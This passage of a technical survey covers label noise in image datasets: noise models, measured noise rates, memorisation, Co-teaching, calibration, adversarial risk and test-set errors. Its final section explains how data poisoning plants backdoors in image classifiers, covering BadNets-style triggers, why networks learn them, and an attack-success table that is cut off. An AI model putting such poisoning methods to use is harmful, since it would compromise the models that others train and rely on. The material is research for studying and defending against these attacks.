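The model gives each worker $w$ a personal transition matrix, where $T^{(w)}_{ij}$ is the probability that this worker answers $j$ when the true class is $i$. If $m$ workers give the answers $a_1, \dots, a_m$ for an image, and $p_i$ is the share of images whose true class is $i$, then

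$$\Pr(\hat{y} = i \mid a_1, \dots, a_m) \;\propto\; p_i \prod_{w=1}^{m} T^{(w)}_{i\,a_w}.$$

Both the true classes and the matrices are initially unknown. The method first treats the majority answer for each image as true and counts how often each worker departs from it, which gives a first estimate of every matrix. It then uses the formula to recalculate the probability of each class for each image, re-estimates the matrices from those probabilities, and repeats these two steps until the estimates barely change.

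Suppose worker A is right 95% of the time and workers B and C are right 60% of the time, on a dataset that is half cats and half dogs. A answers "cat" and the other two answer "dog". A majority vote would give "dog". In the model, "cat" gets a score of $0.95 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.152$ and "dog" gets $0.05 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.018$, so the probability that the image is a cat is 89%. A worker who always clicks "yes" has no effect on the model's result, because that answer is equally likely whatever the image shows and so multiplies every class's score by the same number.

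This helps a lot with careless workers but very little with misleading images, because the model still assumes that workers err independently given the true class. If four workers mistake a pet ferret for a black-footed ferret and one zoologist disagrees, the four workers' agreement may lead the method to rate the zoologist as unreliable. Beyer and colleagues gave the original label an extra vote on animal images to try to compensate for this lack of expertise.

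### Five errors in 1,500 images

Deng and colleagues, who created ImageNet, asked an independent group to verify the images in 80 classes of mammals and vehicles, and on average 99.7% passed. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) describes a second check, in which its authors examined 1,500 test images and found 5 errors, which also works out to 99.7% correct.

The test and validation images came from the same pool, which the organisers divided at random. If about 12% of the test labels are wrong, as ReImageNet found for the validation set, the 1,500 images should have contained around 180 errors. Even if only the roughly 6% that both ReImageNet and ReaL mark as wrong are counted, there should have been about 90.

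The gap is too large to be due to chance. The most likely explanation is that the checkers also saw one proposed label at a time and judged whether it seemed to fit. A checker would accept "Saharan horned viper" for a sidewinder unless they knew snakes, and "canoe" for a kayak if they used the word loosely. A second check of this kind catches careless mistakes but repeats those caused by asking about only one label at a time.

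### Labels from web text

Many datasets use text from the web as labels instead of asking workers to label the images. Common sources are the search term, the text around the picture, and *alt text*, a description in the page's code that browsers show when a picture fails to load and screen readers read aloud to blind users.

People who post images online rarely write the accompanying text to name the object in the picture. The caption under a holiday photo may give the place and the year. A shop's alt text may contain a brand name and search keywords, and other sites use the file name as alt text. Text next to a picture of a jacket may describe the trousers that go with it. A Flickr user may tag a whole album from a dog show "whippet", including the photos of the car park.

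Li and Zhu describe how software labeled Clothing1M, a set of about a million shop photos, using the text around each photo. The software searched that text for 14 class names, such as "shirt" and "dress". If it found exactly one, that became the label, and otherwise it discarded the photo. This rule removes listings that mention both a jacket and a shirt, but if the text mentions only the shirt and the photo shows mainly the jacket, the label will be wrong.

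Search terms are better labels than they used to be. Deng and colleagues thought that only 10% to 25% of the images in the raw collection behind CIFAR-10 were clean. Li and Zhu put the share of correct labels at about 80% in WebVision, a later dataset of about 2.5 million images that Google and Flickr returned for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The older collection covered far more nouns, many of them obscure, but search engines have also changed. *Image recognition from raw labels collected without annotators* (2019) used only Flickr for its 1.45 million images because Google's image search already relied on models trained on human labels. A label from a modern search engine may therefore depend on a good deal of human labelling that the dataset's makers never see.

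Collections of captioned images for training image-text models have no fixed list of classes, so their noise rate depends on where one draws the line between a loose caption and a wrong one. For LAION-5B, a collection of more than five billion image-caption pairs, software drew that line by keeping a pair only if the CLIP model rated the image and its alt text as similar enough. Such a filter can remove pairs whose caption is a file name or an advertising slogan, but it is much less likely to remove a photo of a pet ferret captioned "black-footed ferret", because the caption is so close to what the picture shows.

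### Measured noise rates

The best-known estimates come from datasets of the 2010s and early 2020s. Li and Zhu collected the three web figures in this table. The CIFAR figures come from CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, its counterpart for a similar dataset with 100 classes.

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Basis of the estimate | Noise rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food-101N | Search terms for 101 dishes | Yes-or-no checks of 60,000 labels | 18.4% |
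| WebVision | Search terms for ImageNet classes | Yes-or-no checks by crowd workers | about 20% |
| Clothing1M | One keyword in shop text | Corrected labels for about 72,000 images | 38.5% |
| CIFAR-10N | One worker | Comparison with the original labels | about 18% |
| CIFAR-10N | Majority of three workers | Comparison with the original labels | about 9% |
| CIFAR-10N | A wrong answer, if any of the three gave one | Comparison with the original labels | about 40% |
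| CIFAR-100N | One worker | Comparison with the original labels | about 40% |

These figures are not a sound basis for ranking the datasets. A yes-or-no check tends to miss look-alikes, as it did in ImageNet, so the rates for Food-101N and WebVision may be too low. Clothing1M has separate classes for "knitwear" and "sweater", so some of its 38.5% may be disagreement over which word to use. The CIFAR-10N rates are the most trustworthy because CIFAR-10's own labels are very clean, but they range from 9% to 40% depending only on how one combines the same three sets of answers.

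Training annotators helps reduce wrong labels. For ANIMAL-10N, a dataset of five pairs of easily confused animals such as wolves and coyotes, 15 students each labelled 4,000 search results after an hour of instruction. Li and Zhu put its noise rate at about 8%, well under half that of a single CIFAR-10N worker, though the two tasks also differ in other ways.

To build datasets with a chosen noise rate, researchers at Google collected web images for the classes of two existing datasets and had people check the labels. They then replaced some of the clean images with mislabelled web images until they reached the chosen rate, up to 80%. With these *controlled web-noise* sets, experimenters can vary the rate of real mistakes while keeping the type of error the same.

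A more recent audit covers test sets that other researchers built on ImageNet's classes. Volkov and colleagues used two models that tend to make different mistakes: GPT-5.4 and a large version of SigLIP 2, which matches images to text. They looked only at images for which both models gave the same answer. On ImageNet, 4.7% of these shared answers were wrong according to ReImageNet. On ImageNet-V2, 11.2% of the shared answers contradicted the set's own labels. Attributing the difference to label errors gives

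$$(0.1115 - 0.0474) \times 6{,}801 \approx 436$$

mislabelled images out of 10,000. For ImageNet-Sketch, a collection of drawings, the same method gives 2,861 out of 50,889.

Volkov and colleagues call these numbers lower bounds, assuming that the models do equally well on both kinds of image. That assumption seems doubtful for drawings, and more doubtful for ImageNet-A, where they estimate 433 label errors in 7,500 photos. The makers of ImageNet-A chose photos that classifiers got wrong, so some of the 433 are probably mistakes by the models. The figures are better used as a rough guide to where to look for wrong labels.

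### When models write the labels

Developers increasingly use multimodal language models to label images. The most detailed comparison with people is a case study by Kisel and colleagues, who had already relabelled 31,250 ImageNet images with trained annotators. They went back to the 2,972 images for which the annotators had rejected the original label and given at least one valid class. For each image, an annotator saw four suggestions in random order, without their sources: GPT-4o's answer (from a 2024 model), the annotators' first labels, ImageNet's label and SigLIP 2's answer.

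GPT-4o had given a usable answer that contradicted the first labels for about 1,520 of these images.

| Second decision on the disputed images | One first label | Several first labels |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted GPT-4o's answer or added it | 52.6% | 49.5% |
| Kept at least one first label and added nothing from GPT-4o | 30.9% | 47.5% |
| Made some other change | 16.5% | 3.0% |

These disputed images make up only about 5% of the relabelled ones, and the roughly 780 changes in GPT-4o's favour amount to 2.5%. Hiding the sources of the labels prevents favouritism towards the model, but the annotators may still have been too ready to accept a plausible label, as ImageNet's workers were.

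Volkov and colleagues conclude from their later work that a language model alone does better than crowd workers who lack training or expertise. Letting one relabel ImageNet unsupervised would still be a bad idea, given their results. On the 48,114 images with at least one valid class, ImageNet's label is right for 91.4% and GPT-5.4's answer for 77.6%. Replacing every label with GPT-5.4's answer would correct 1,831 wrong labels but make 8,439 right ones wrong.

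This doesn't refute their claim, because GPT-5.4 had a harder task than ImageNet's workers, who could discard doubtful candidates while the model had to name something in every picture. The workers in *From ImageNet to Image Classification* had a task closer to the model's. They chose the main object from a short list that included ImageNet's label, and their choice matched that label for only about 80% of images. GPT-5.4 matched it for 72.5% without a short list.

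Models also sometimes give an answer that isn't on the list of classes, a mistake people seldom make. Kisel and colleagues gave GPT-4o all 1,000 class names, and 5.3% of its answers were something else, such as "seagull" for an albatross. For LLaVA-OneVision, an open model, the share was 26.8%. The shares rose to 16.4% and 42.5% on images that contain no ImageNet object. For those images, an answer from outside the list may well be the most accurate one, and software that forces every answer onto the nearest class would hide it and create an open-set error.

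A different problem appears when a model receives several images at once. Kisel and colleagues sent GPT-4o images in batches of ten. When the batches were random, its answers matched ImageNet's labels 75.8% of the time. When all ten images had the same ImageNet label, the match rose to 86.0%, because the model tended to give the whole batch one answer. Its accuracy on the corrected labels rose much less, from 80.8% to 84.6%, so much of the extra agreement was with labels that the annotators had rejected. Someone who has a model check downloaded search results in batches would run the same risk, since the model could give the wrong images the same label as the right ones.

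Errors are also correlated between models. Kisel and colleagues found that classifiers trained on ImageNet make very similar mistakes, and that multimodal language models make somewhat different ones. Even so, the errors of the two kinds of model are not independent. GPT-5.4 is wrong on 22.4% of images under ReImageNet and the large SigLIP 2 on 11.0%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 2.5% of images, often with different answers. If the two models agree about as often on ImageNet as they do on ImageNet-V2, which is 68% of the time, they give the same wrong answer on about 3.2%. A few of these may be mistakes in ReImageNet, but shared errors clearly weaken a vote among models, as they do a vote among people.

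In *NoiseGPT*, Wang, Huang and colleagues ask a multimodal model whether a given label is right, because such models perform poorly when they have to choose among many classes. They show the model a correct and an incorrect example, and it answers "true" or "false" for the image in question. ImageNet's workers answered nearly the same question, and they too often accepted labels from similar classes. Some of the tests of NoiseGPT use symmetric noise, in which a random wrong label is usually far from the truth, but a model that rejects "truck" for a cat may still accept "tabby" for a tiger cat.

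### Which noise model fits best

Symmetric noise, which makes every wrong label equally likely, poorly describes nearly all the errors above. People confuse wolves with coyotes and laptops with notebook computers, but hardly anyone labels a wolf "laptop". Asymmetric noise is better because it can make these confusions more likely than others, but it still gives every wolf image the same chance of being labeled "coyote", however much the animal looks like one.

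CIFAR-10N offers a simple test of whether errors fall evenly on all images. On average a single worker's label is wrong 17.7% of the time. If every image had that same chance of an error from each of three independent workers, at least one of the three would be wrong for

$$1 - 0.823^3 \approx 44\%$$

of images, and two or more would be wrong for about 8.3%. In fact at least one is wrong for only 40%, while the majority label is wrong for 9%, although two wrong workers often give different answers and so don't form a majority. The errors are concentrated on certain images. Part of the reason is that cats are harder than ships, which asymmetric noise can represent. The rest must come from differences between individual pictures or from workers with unequal skill, and since blurred and unusual pictures plainly do mislead people, instance-dependent noise is the best fit for crowd labels.

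Even instance-dependent noise models, in which the chance of a wrong label depends on the image, don't fully describe web labels. In Clothing1M, the errors depend on the text that shops wrote beside the images, so two identical photos of a jacket can have different labels because one listing mentions a shirt. A realistic model also needs to include open-set noise, because web searches return pictures of things outside the class list.

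Li and Zhu argue that artificial noise is either unrealistic or hard to control. As a compromise, they measure how often people mislabelled each class in CIFAR-10N as each other class, and where the mislabelled images lie among the features a network extracts. They then generate new errors with the same two properties. These errors are closer to crowd noise than those from symmetric flipping, but they copy the mistakes of workers who saw small, centred pictures from ten familiar classes. There is little reason to expect shop listings or alt text to go wrong in the same way.

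## What wrong labels do to a deep network

The usual argument that label noise makes deep networks unreliable has three steps. First, a large network can fit any labels, including wrong ones. Second, it fits the right labels before the wrong ones during training. Third, once it has fitted the wrong ones, it makes more mistakes on new images. The evidence for the first two steps is strong. The third holds in many experiments, but some networks learn well from data in which most labels are wrong.

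### Networks can fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced every label in CIFAR-10 with a random one and trained several standard networks on the result. A small version of Inception, an image classifier, reached 100% accuracy on the 50,000 random training labels but 9.78% on test images, about what guessing would give. Trained on the real labels with the same settings, it also reached 100% on the training set but scored 85.75% on the test set. On ImageNet, a larger Inception fitted 95.2% of more than a million random labels without being tuned for the task.

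A random label has nothing to do with its picture, so the network can only fit it by learning the answer for that one picture, which researchers call *memorisation*. Memorisation takes few parameters. Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer network with $2n + d$ parameters can represent any labelling of $n$ samples of $d$ numbers each. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 images of $32 \times 32 \times 3 = 3{,}072$ numbers, that is 103,072 parameters, and the small Inception has 16 times as many.

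Regularisation, meaning any setting that discourages complicated solutions, didn't reliably prevent memorisation. The ImageNet network still fitted about 90% of the random labels with its usual regularisers on. But AlexNet, an older network, failed to fit random labels on CIFAR-10 when training penalised large parameters.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on deep learning theory, concludes from the experiment only that a network's architecture can't by itself explain why it works on new images, since the same architecture also fits nonsense. This doesn't mean that networks only memorise. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats it as a puzzle that a perfect fit to real training data so often does no harm.

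### The right labels come first

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues trained a simple network for a single pass over the data from each of 100 random starting points. With real data, the network got some images right almost every time and others wrong almost every time. With random data, the images differed much less in difficulty. This suggests that the easy images fit patterns that many images share, and that training finds those patterns early.

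They then randomised between 20% and 80% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the network had fitted most of its training labels, and fell as it fitted the rest.

Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, explain this order through the size of each image's influence on training. Let $p_c$ be the probability that the network gives to class $c$, and let $y_c$ be 1 if $c$ is the recorded label and 0 otherwise. Each image then pushes the network's score for class $c$ up or down in proportion to

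$$y_c - p_c.$$

Consider the cats in a dataset with ten classes and 40% symmetric noise. At the start $p_{\text{cat}}$ is about 0.1 for all of them. A correctly labeled cat pushes the "cat" score up by 0.9, and a mislabeled cat pushes it down by only 0.1. The average push is

$$0.6 \times 0.9 - 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.5,$$

so the network learns to associate what cats have in common with "cat". It starts to answer "cat" even for many cats with another label.

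The average push shrinks as $p_{\text{cat}}$ rises and reaches zero at 0.6, because $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.4 \times 0.6$. Features common to all cats then can't reduce the loss any further, so the network can only reduce it by using details peculiar to individual pictures. Each mislabeled cat now pushes harder (0.6) than each correctly labeled one (0.4), and if training continues, the network memorises the mislabeled cats.

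Liu and colleagues saw this sequence in ResNet-34, a 34-layer network, trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped at random. They also proved that it occurs even without a deep network, in a linear classifier that separates two clouds of points, provided the clouds are tight and the number of dimensions is comparable to the number of samples.

### What memorisation costs

A fall in accuracy late in training is one sign that memorisation does damage, and the effect of preventing memorisation is another. Liu and colleagues' method, early-learning regularization, adds a term to the training objective that keeps the network's predictions close to a running average of its earlier ones. The network still trains on the same noisy labels, so most of the difference in this table probably comes from memorisation, though the extra term may also help in other ways.

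| Labels redrawn at random | Actual noise rate | Test accuracy, ordinary training | Test accuracy, early-learning regularization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 87.0% | 91.2% |
| 40% | 36% | 81.9% | 89.2% |
| 60% | 54% | 74.1% | 86.1% |
| 80% | 72% | 53.8% | 73.9% |

(The actual rates are lower because a tenth of the redrawn labels happen to be right.)

The network can also repeat the errors in its training labels when it classifies new images. In *Co-teaching*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2018) relabelled 45% of the images in each MNIST class as one particular wrong class. An ordinary network trained on these labels classified 56.5% of the clean test images correctly, close to the 55% of training labels that were right.

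### A hundred random labels for every correct one

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*. They kept a fixed set of correctly labeled images and added $\alpha$ randomly labeled images for each one. On MNIST with $\alpha = 100$, a small convolutional network still reached 91% accuracy. Only about 11% of all labels were right in that case, compared with 10% if every label had been random. On CIFAR-10 with $\alpha = 10$, where about 82% of labels were wrong, a 101-layer ResNet reached 85%. Liu and colleagues report 53.8% for ordinary training at a lower noise rate of 72%.

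The number of correct labels is part of the explanation. In most noise experiments, each wrong label replaces a right one. When Liu and colleagues redraw 80% of CIFAR-10's labels, only about 14,000 of the 50,000 remain correct. Rolnick and colleagues instead add wrong labels without removing any correct ones. They found that the number of correct labels matters more than the number of wrong ones, and that the network needs more correct labels as $\alpha$ rises, with the requirement growing slightly faster than $\alpha$ itself. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, it needed about 2,000 correctly labeled images at $\alpha = 10$ and about 10,000 at $\alpha = 50$.

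The design also made memorisation impossible, because most of the added samples were copies of the original images with random labels. A CIFAR-10 image at $\alpha = 10$ therefore appeared about 11 times, on average twice with its correct label and once with each of the nine others. A network cannot fit contradictory labels for the same image, so the best it can do is learn how often each label occurs, and the correct one occurs most often.

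Rolnick and colleagues checked for this problem by taking 2,500 correctly labeled MNIST images and drawing the noisy samples either from copies of these or from the rest of the dataset. The results were almost identical. This is reassuring, but MNIST is an easy dataset, and the rest of it has only 57,500 images, so the check can't have gone beyond $\alpha = 23$. The check also doesn't show that a network could resist memorising ten random labels per correct one on CIFAR-10 if every image were different.

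Open-set noise, which consists of images from outside the dataset's classes, did less damage in a test on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100 images with random CIFAR-10 labels did about half as much damage as mislabeled CIFAR-10 images, and images of pure static did none. A wrong label apparently does the most harm when its image resembles the ones the network has to classify.

### The tolerance threshold

If a network does learn label frequencies instead of single labels, how much noise can it take? Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, prove that the limit under symmetric noise is a noise rate of $(K-1)/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes. Let $p_k(x)$ be the probability that image $x$ belongs to class $k$, and $q_k(x)$ the probability that its recorded label is $k$. With noise rate $\rho$,

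$$q_k(x) = \frac{\rho}{K-1} + \left(1 - \rho - \frac{\rho}{K-1}\right) p_k(x).$$

As long as the bracket is positive, $q_k$ increases with $p_k$, so the most probable label is also the most probable class. The bracket reaches zero at $\rho = (K-1)/K$. For ten classes that is 90%, where all ten labels are equally likely and carry no information.

If all the errors in a class go to one other class, the limit on the noise rate is only 50%, and it can be lower for ambiguous images. Suppose 30% of cats are labeled "dog" and 30% of dogs are labeled "frog", and a blurred animal has a 60% chance of being a cat and a 40% chance of being a dog. Its label is "cat" with probability $0.6 \times 0.7 = 0.42$ and "dog" with probability $0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.46$. A network that learns these frequencies perfectly will answer "dog", even though the animal is more likely to be a cat.

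The proof also assumes unlimited samples and a network whose predicted probabilities approach the true label frequencies as the number of samples grows. With finite data, the right label may be the most probable one and still appear less often than a wrong one. Suppose a network pools the labels of $n$ pictures so similar that it must give them all the same answer. The last column below gives the $n$ at which the right label's expected lead over one particular wrong label is two standard deviations. At that $n$, the right label is about 98% likely to be ahead of that wrong label.

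| Noise, with ten classes | Right label | Most common wrong label | Pictures needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, 40% | 60% | 4.4% | about 5 |
| Symmetric, 80% | 20% | 8.9% | about 90 |
| Symmetric, 89% | 11% | 9.9% | about 6,800 |
| To one class, 45% | 55% | 45% | about 400 |

The number of examples needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between the two labels, so a dataset can be below the threshold and still be far too small. CIFAR-10 has fewer than 6,800 images of cats in total, let alone 6,800 near-identical ones.

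This resolves most of the conflict. A network that pools many labels can tolerate a lot of random noise, while one that memorises in effect relies on a single label wherever a new image is close to a mislabeled one. Whether a network pools or memorises depends on the amount of data and on how training proceeds. Priebe and colleagues found that accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 fell only slowly until the noise was near the limit, even without forcing their networks to meet the theorem's conditions. In Liu and colleagues' results for ordinary training, accuracy fell much faster. The theory for very large networks also requires a suitable step size and number of training steps, so its guarantees don't cover a network trained until it fits every label.

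The effect of wrong labels on large image-text models is harder to predict, and none of the experiments above tested it. These models train on far more data than any of the networks above, which should favour pooling, but the errors in their captions aren't random.

### The small-loss rule and Co-teaching

Because networks fit wrong labels late, a label that fits badly early in training is suspect. The usual measure of fit is the loss, $-\log p_{\tilde{y}}$, where $p_{\tilde{y}}$ is the probability that the network gives to the recorded label. If a network early in training gives a picture 70% for "cat" and 10% for "dog", the loss is 0.36 for the label "cat" and 2.30 for the label "dog". The *small-loss rule* is to train only on the samples with the lowest losses, on the assumption that their labels are mostly right.

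A network that selects its own training data can entrench its mistakes. If it picks a mislabeled image and trains on it, the loss on that image falls, which makes it likelier to pick the image again. Han and colleagues designed Co-teaching to break this loop. It trains two networks with the same architecture but different random starting points, as follows:

1. Take a batch of 128 training images and compute each network's loss on every image.
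2. For each network, select the share $R$ of the batch on which it has the lowest loss.
3. Update each network using only the images that the other one selected.
4. After each pass over the dataset, reduce $R$.

In the main experiments, the share after $T$ passes is

$$R(T) = 1 - \rho \cdot \min\!\left(\frac{T}{10},\, 1\right).$$

Both networks start by training on all the data, since they aren't yet memorising anything, and after ten passes they discard a share equal to the noise rate. At 45% noise, they then keep about 70 images from each batch of 128. The two networks make somewhat different mistakes, so a mislabeled image that one fails to discard may still have little effect on the other.

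The table gives Han and colleagues' test accuracies on CIFAR-10. MentorNet, as they used it, applies the small-loss rule with a single network.

| Noise | Ordinary training | MentorNet | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, 20% | 76.3% | 80.8% | 82.3% |
| Symmetric, 50% | 48.9% | 71.1% | 74.0% |
| To one class, 45% | 49.5% | 58.1% | 72.6% |

Co-teaching's second network helps most when the errors go to one class, but on CIFAR-100 with this kind of noise, the method raised accuracy only from 32.0% to 34.8%.

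The experimenters gave the method the true noise rate, which nobody knows for a real dataset. Han and colleagues suggest estimating it from validation data, but a bad estimate can greatly reduce accuracy. On MNIST with 45% of labels moved to one class, accuracy was 87.6% when the method discarded as many images as there were errors, and 66.7% when it discarded half as many. Discarding 25% more images than there were errors raised accuracy to 97.9%, presumably because the selection isn't perfect and a stricter cut removes more of the errors. Discarding 50% more lowered it to 69.5%.

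### Where the small-loss rule fails

A high loss means that the network hasn't learned to predict the label, and a wrong label is only one possible reason. Xia, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Sample Selection with Uncertainty of Losses for Learning with Noisy Labels*, point out that correctly labeled images from rare classes also have high losses early in training, because the network has trained on few like them. A rule that discards high-loss images removes them, so the network never trains on them and their losses stay high.

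Suppose a dataset has 10,000 images, of which 2,000 are mislabeled and 200 are correctly labeled pictures of a rare class. If a rule discards the 2,000 images with the highest losses and all 200 rare images are among them, at least 200 wrong labels stay in the training set and the rare class disappears. Overall accuracy would hardly show this, because the rare class is only 2% of the data.

Xia and colleagues change the ranking in two ways. They average each sample's loss over several passes, giving less weight to extreme values, so that one unstable prediction doesn't determine the sample's rank. They then subtract from this average a bonus that is larger for samples the method has rarely selected. As a result, the network occasionally trains on an image from a rare class. If the image's loss then falls, it was probably worth keeping. The bonus has to be small because it also makes the method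 more likely to select mislabeled images.

Unusual pictures of common classes have the same problem. In *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020), Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues inspected the training images that networks trained to resist adversarial attacks had failed to fit. Some were mislabeled, and others were correctly labeled but atypical. Liu and colleagues add that selecting samples with small losses slows training, because most of them are easy and the network has little left to learn from them.

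The rule can also keep wrong labels, because it assumes that most images with a given label are labeled correctly. If all the training images labeled "canoe" showed kayaks, as in ImageNet's validation set, the network would learn that simple pattern early. Those labels would have small losses, so the rule would keep them all.

### Results on real noise

Real label errors are often systematic, so results on synthetic noise may not carry over to them. Liu and colleagues compare methods on the shop photos of Clothing1M, each starting from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. Ordinary training reaches 69.1% accuracy, while the best two methods, DivideMix and an extended version of early-learning regularization, both reach about 74.8%. That gain of under six points is much smaller than the 12 points that the simpler version of early-learning regularization gained on CIFAR-10 with 60% of labels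 redrawn. Clothing1M's overlapping classes may be part of the reason, since no method can do much about them.

On a 50-class subset of WebVision, Co-teaching reached 63.6% accuracy, while two other methods reached between 77% and 78%. DivideMix selects samples much as Co-teaching does, but it also trains on the rejected images, without their labels. Li and Zhu conclude that methods of this type handle noisy labels best.

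### Confidence

A network is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Label noise can make a network overconfident or underconfident.

A network that learns label frequencies becomes underconfident. With 40% symmetric noise it gives even an obvious cat a probability of 60% for "cat", because 60% of such pictures have that label, although its answer is right nearly every time. If the noise rate is known, the formula for $q_k$ above can be solved for $p_k$. For ten classes, this turns the 60% back into

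$$\frac{0.6 - 0.4/9}{1 - 0.4 - 0.4/9} = 1.$$

Memorising labels tends to make a network overconfident. To bring its training loss close to zero, the network has to assign almost 100% probability to every recorded label, right or wrong. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, a network trained in the ordinary way with 40% of labels redrawn classified 81.9% of new images correctly. If the network were as sure about those images as about its training labels, its confidence would be about 18 points too high. This is an upper limit, because networks are usually less sure about images they haven't seen.

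### Adversarial perturbations

An *adversarial perturbation* is a change to an image, usually too small for people to notice, that makes a classifier give a wrong answer. The *adversarial risk* is the probability that a change of at most size $r$ can do this to a new image:

$$R_{\text{adv}}(f) = \Pr_x\left[\text{some } z \text{ within } r \text{ of } x \text{ has } f(z) \neq f^*(x)\right],$$

where $f$ is the classifier and $f^*(x)$ the true class. Sanyal and colleagues show that fitting wrong labels can raise this risk even when ordinary accuracy stays high. If the network has memorised a cat as "dog", then anyone can turn a sufficiently similar cat into a "dog" by moving it towards the memorised picture. The more mislabeled pictures there are, the more new images lie close to one.

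Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, turn this into a general theorem. Let $N$ be the number of balls of radius $r/2$ needed to cover all possible images. If a dataset has noise rate $\rho$ and at least

$$\frac{8N}{\rho}\log\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

samples, then with probability $1-\delta$ every classifier that fits all its labels has an adversarial risk of at least a quarter. With so many samples, the balls that contain a good share of all images also contain a mislabeled training image, and any two images in the same ball are at most $r$ apart.

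The theorem applies to every kind of classifier, but it requires far more data than any real dataset contains. Paleka and Sanyal estimate that MNIST would need more than $10^{784}$ samples, although the effect already appears there with 50,000. They also show that the requirement can't be much lower in general, because for some data a classifier can fit a huge number of noisy labels and remain robust. Real networks must therefore fit wrong labels in a way that does more damage than necessary, perhaps by changing their predictions over a wide region around each mislabeled image.

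The measured effect is large. Paleka and Sanyal took figures from an earlier graph for DenseNet-121, another standard network, on CIFAR-10. Reaching 80% adversarial error took a perturbation of about 0.004 with 10% label noise, but only 0.001 with 70%. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, even a perturbation of 0.004 changes each pixel by only about one of its 256 brightness levels. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion in theory: fitting noise can leave test error low while adversarial risk becomes extremely large, even if the function the model should have learned is itself robust.

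Most of this work uses uniformly random errors. Paleka and Sanyal also trained on the mistakes of human annotators and found them less harmful than the same rate of uniform noise, probably because people mislabel pictures that already resemble the other class, where the network's answer is easy to change anyway. Sanyal and colleagues stress that removing the noise doesn't make a network robust, because ordinary training also favours simple class boundaries that pass too close to many images.

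### Wrong test labels and rankings

Wrong labels in a test set leave the network unchanged but distort its score. Let $e$ be the share of wrong test labels, $a$ the model's accuracy on the correctly labeled images, and $m$ the share of mislabeled images for which it predicts the wrong label that the test set expects. Its measured accuracy is

$$(1-e)\,a + e\,m.$$

When some test labels are wrong, a model can raise its measured accuracy by repeating the errors. Suppose 12% of the test labels are wrong. Model A gets 90% of the correctly labeled images right and repeats 20% of the errors, so it scores 81.6%. Model B is a worse classifier, getting only 88% of the correctly labeled images right, but it scores 82.2% because it repeats 40% of the errors.

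In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across ten widely used test sets. They found that the small ResNet-18 would outperform the larger ResNet-50 on ImageNet with corrected labels if the share of originally mislabeled images rose by 6%. Larger networks were apparently better at reproducing the label errors.

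This bias matters more now that researchers compare classifiers trained on ImageNet with multimodal models that were trained on other data and so had less chance to learn ImageNet's labeling patterns. Ranking them by the original labels could easily place a multimodal model below a classifier that is no better at recognizing objects.

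## How a few poisoned images plant a backdoor

Accidentally mislabeled images usually have little in common, so a network often has to memorise their labels one by one. A backdoor attack gives its mislabeled images a common feature, the trigger, so the network can instead learn a rule that links the trigger to the attacker's chosen label.

In the simplest published case, *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg planted backdoors in a network that reads handwritten digits and in another that recognises traffic signs. On the digits, the trigger was a single pixel or a small pattern in the bottom right corner. Gu and colleagues were worried about companies that pay someone else to train their networks, so they let the attacker interfere with any part of training, even setting parameters by hand. In much of the later work, including the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, the attacker controls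 only the training data.

A backdoor is a weakness that the attacker creates during training, whereas an adversarial perturbation exploits a weakness the network already has.

### Why the network learns the trigger

In Zhu and colleagues' poisoned version of CIFAR-10, 4,500 images from nine classes have a white square in the corner and the label "airplane". These include 500 of the 5,000 ships. The other 4,500 ships are unaltered and labeled "ship".

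Suppose, as a simplification, that the network adds up evidence for each class. The features of a ship put the "ship" score ahead of the "airplane" score by $a$, and the square raises the "airplane" score by $b$. Then

$$s_{\text{airplane}} - s_{\text{ship}} = \begin{cases} -a & \text{for an ordinary ship,} \\ b - a & \text{for a ship with the square.} \end{cases}$$

The network needs a large $a$ to fit the ordinary ships and an even larger $b$ to fit the poisoned ones. With $a = 5$ and $b = 10$, and with ship and airplane as the only classes, it gives "airplane" a probability of 0.7% for an ordinary ship and 99.3% for a ship with the square.

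Clean images rarely contain anything like the square, so almost nothing in the clean data stops $b$ from growing. (A car on a white background also has white pixels in that corner, so the network presumably has to learn the square's edges as well as its colour.) $b$ also has to outweigh the evidence for frogs, trucks and the other classes, so the square overrides nearly anything else in the picture. When the square is absent, $b$ doesn't affect how the network classifies the image.

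A backdoor also needs fewer wrong labels than ordinary noise to do serious harm, because a memorised label mostly affects new images that resemble the mislabelled one, while the square affects any image the attacker adds it to.

### What clean accuracy misses

Zhu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on unfiltered CIFAR-10 data under six attacks, once with 4,500 poisoned images (9%) and once with 450 (0.9%).

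| Attack | Trigger | Clean accuracy, 9% | Attack success, 9% | Attack success, 0.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | White square in a corner | 92.33% | 96.31% | 91.83% |
| Blended | Faint cartoon over the whole image | 93.30% | 98.16% | 74.00% |
| TrojanNN | Logo-shaped patch with computed colours | 93.43% | 100.00% | 99.99% |
| SIG | Faint stripes over the whole image | 93.51% | 99.99% | 99.64% |
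| SSBA | Faint noise, different for each image | 92.66% | 98.16% | 72.86% |
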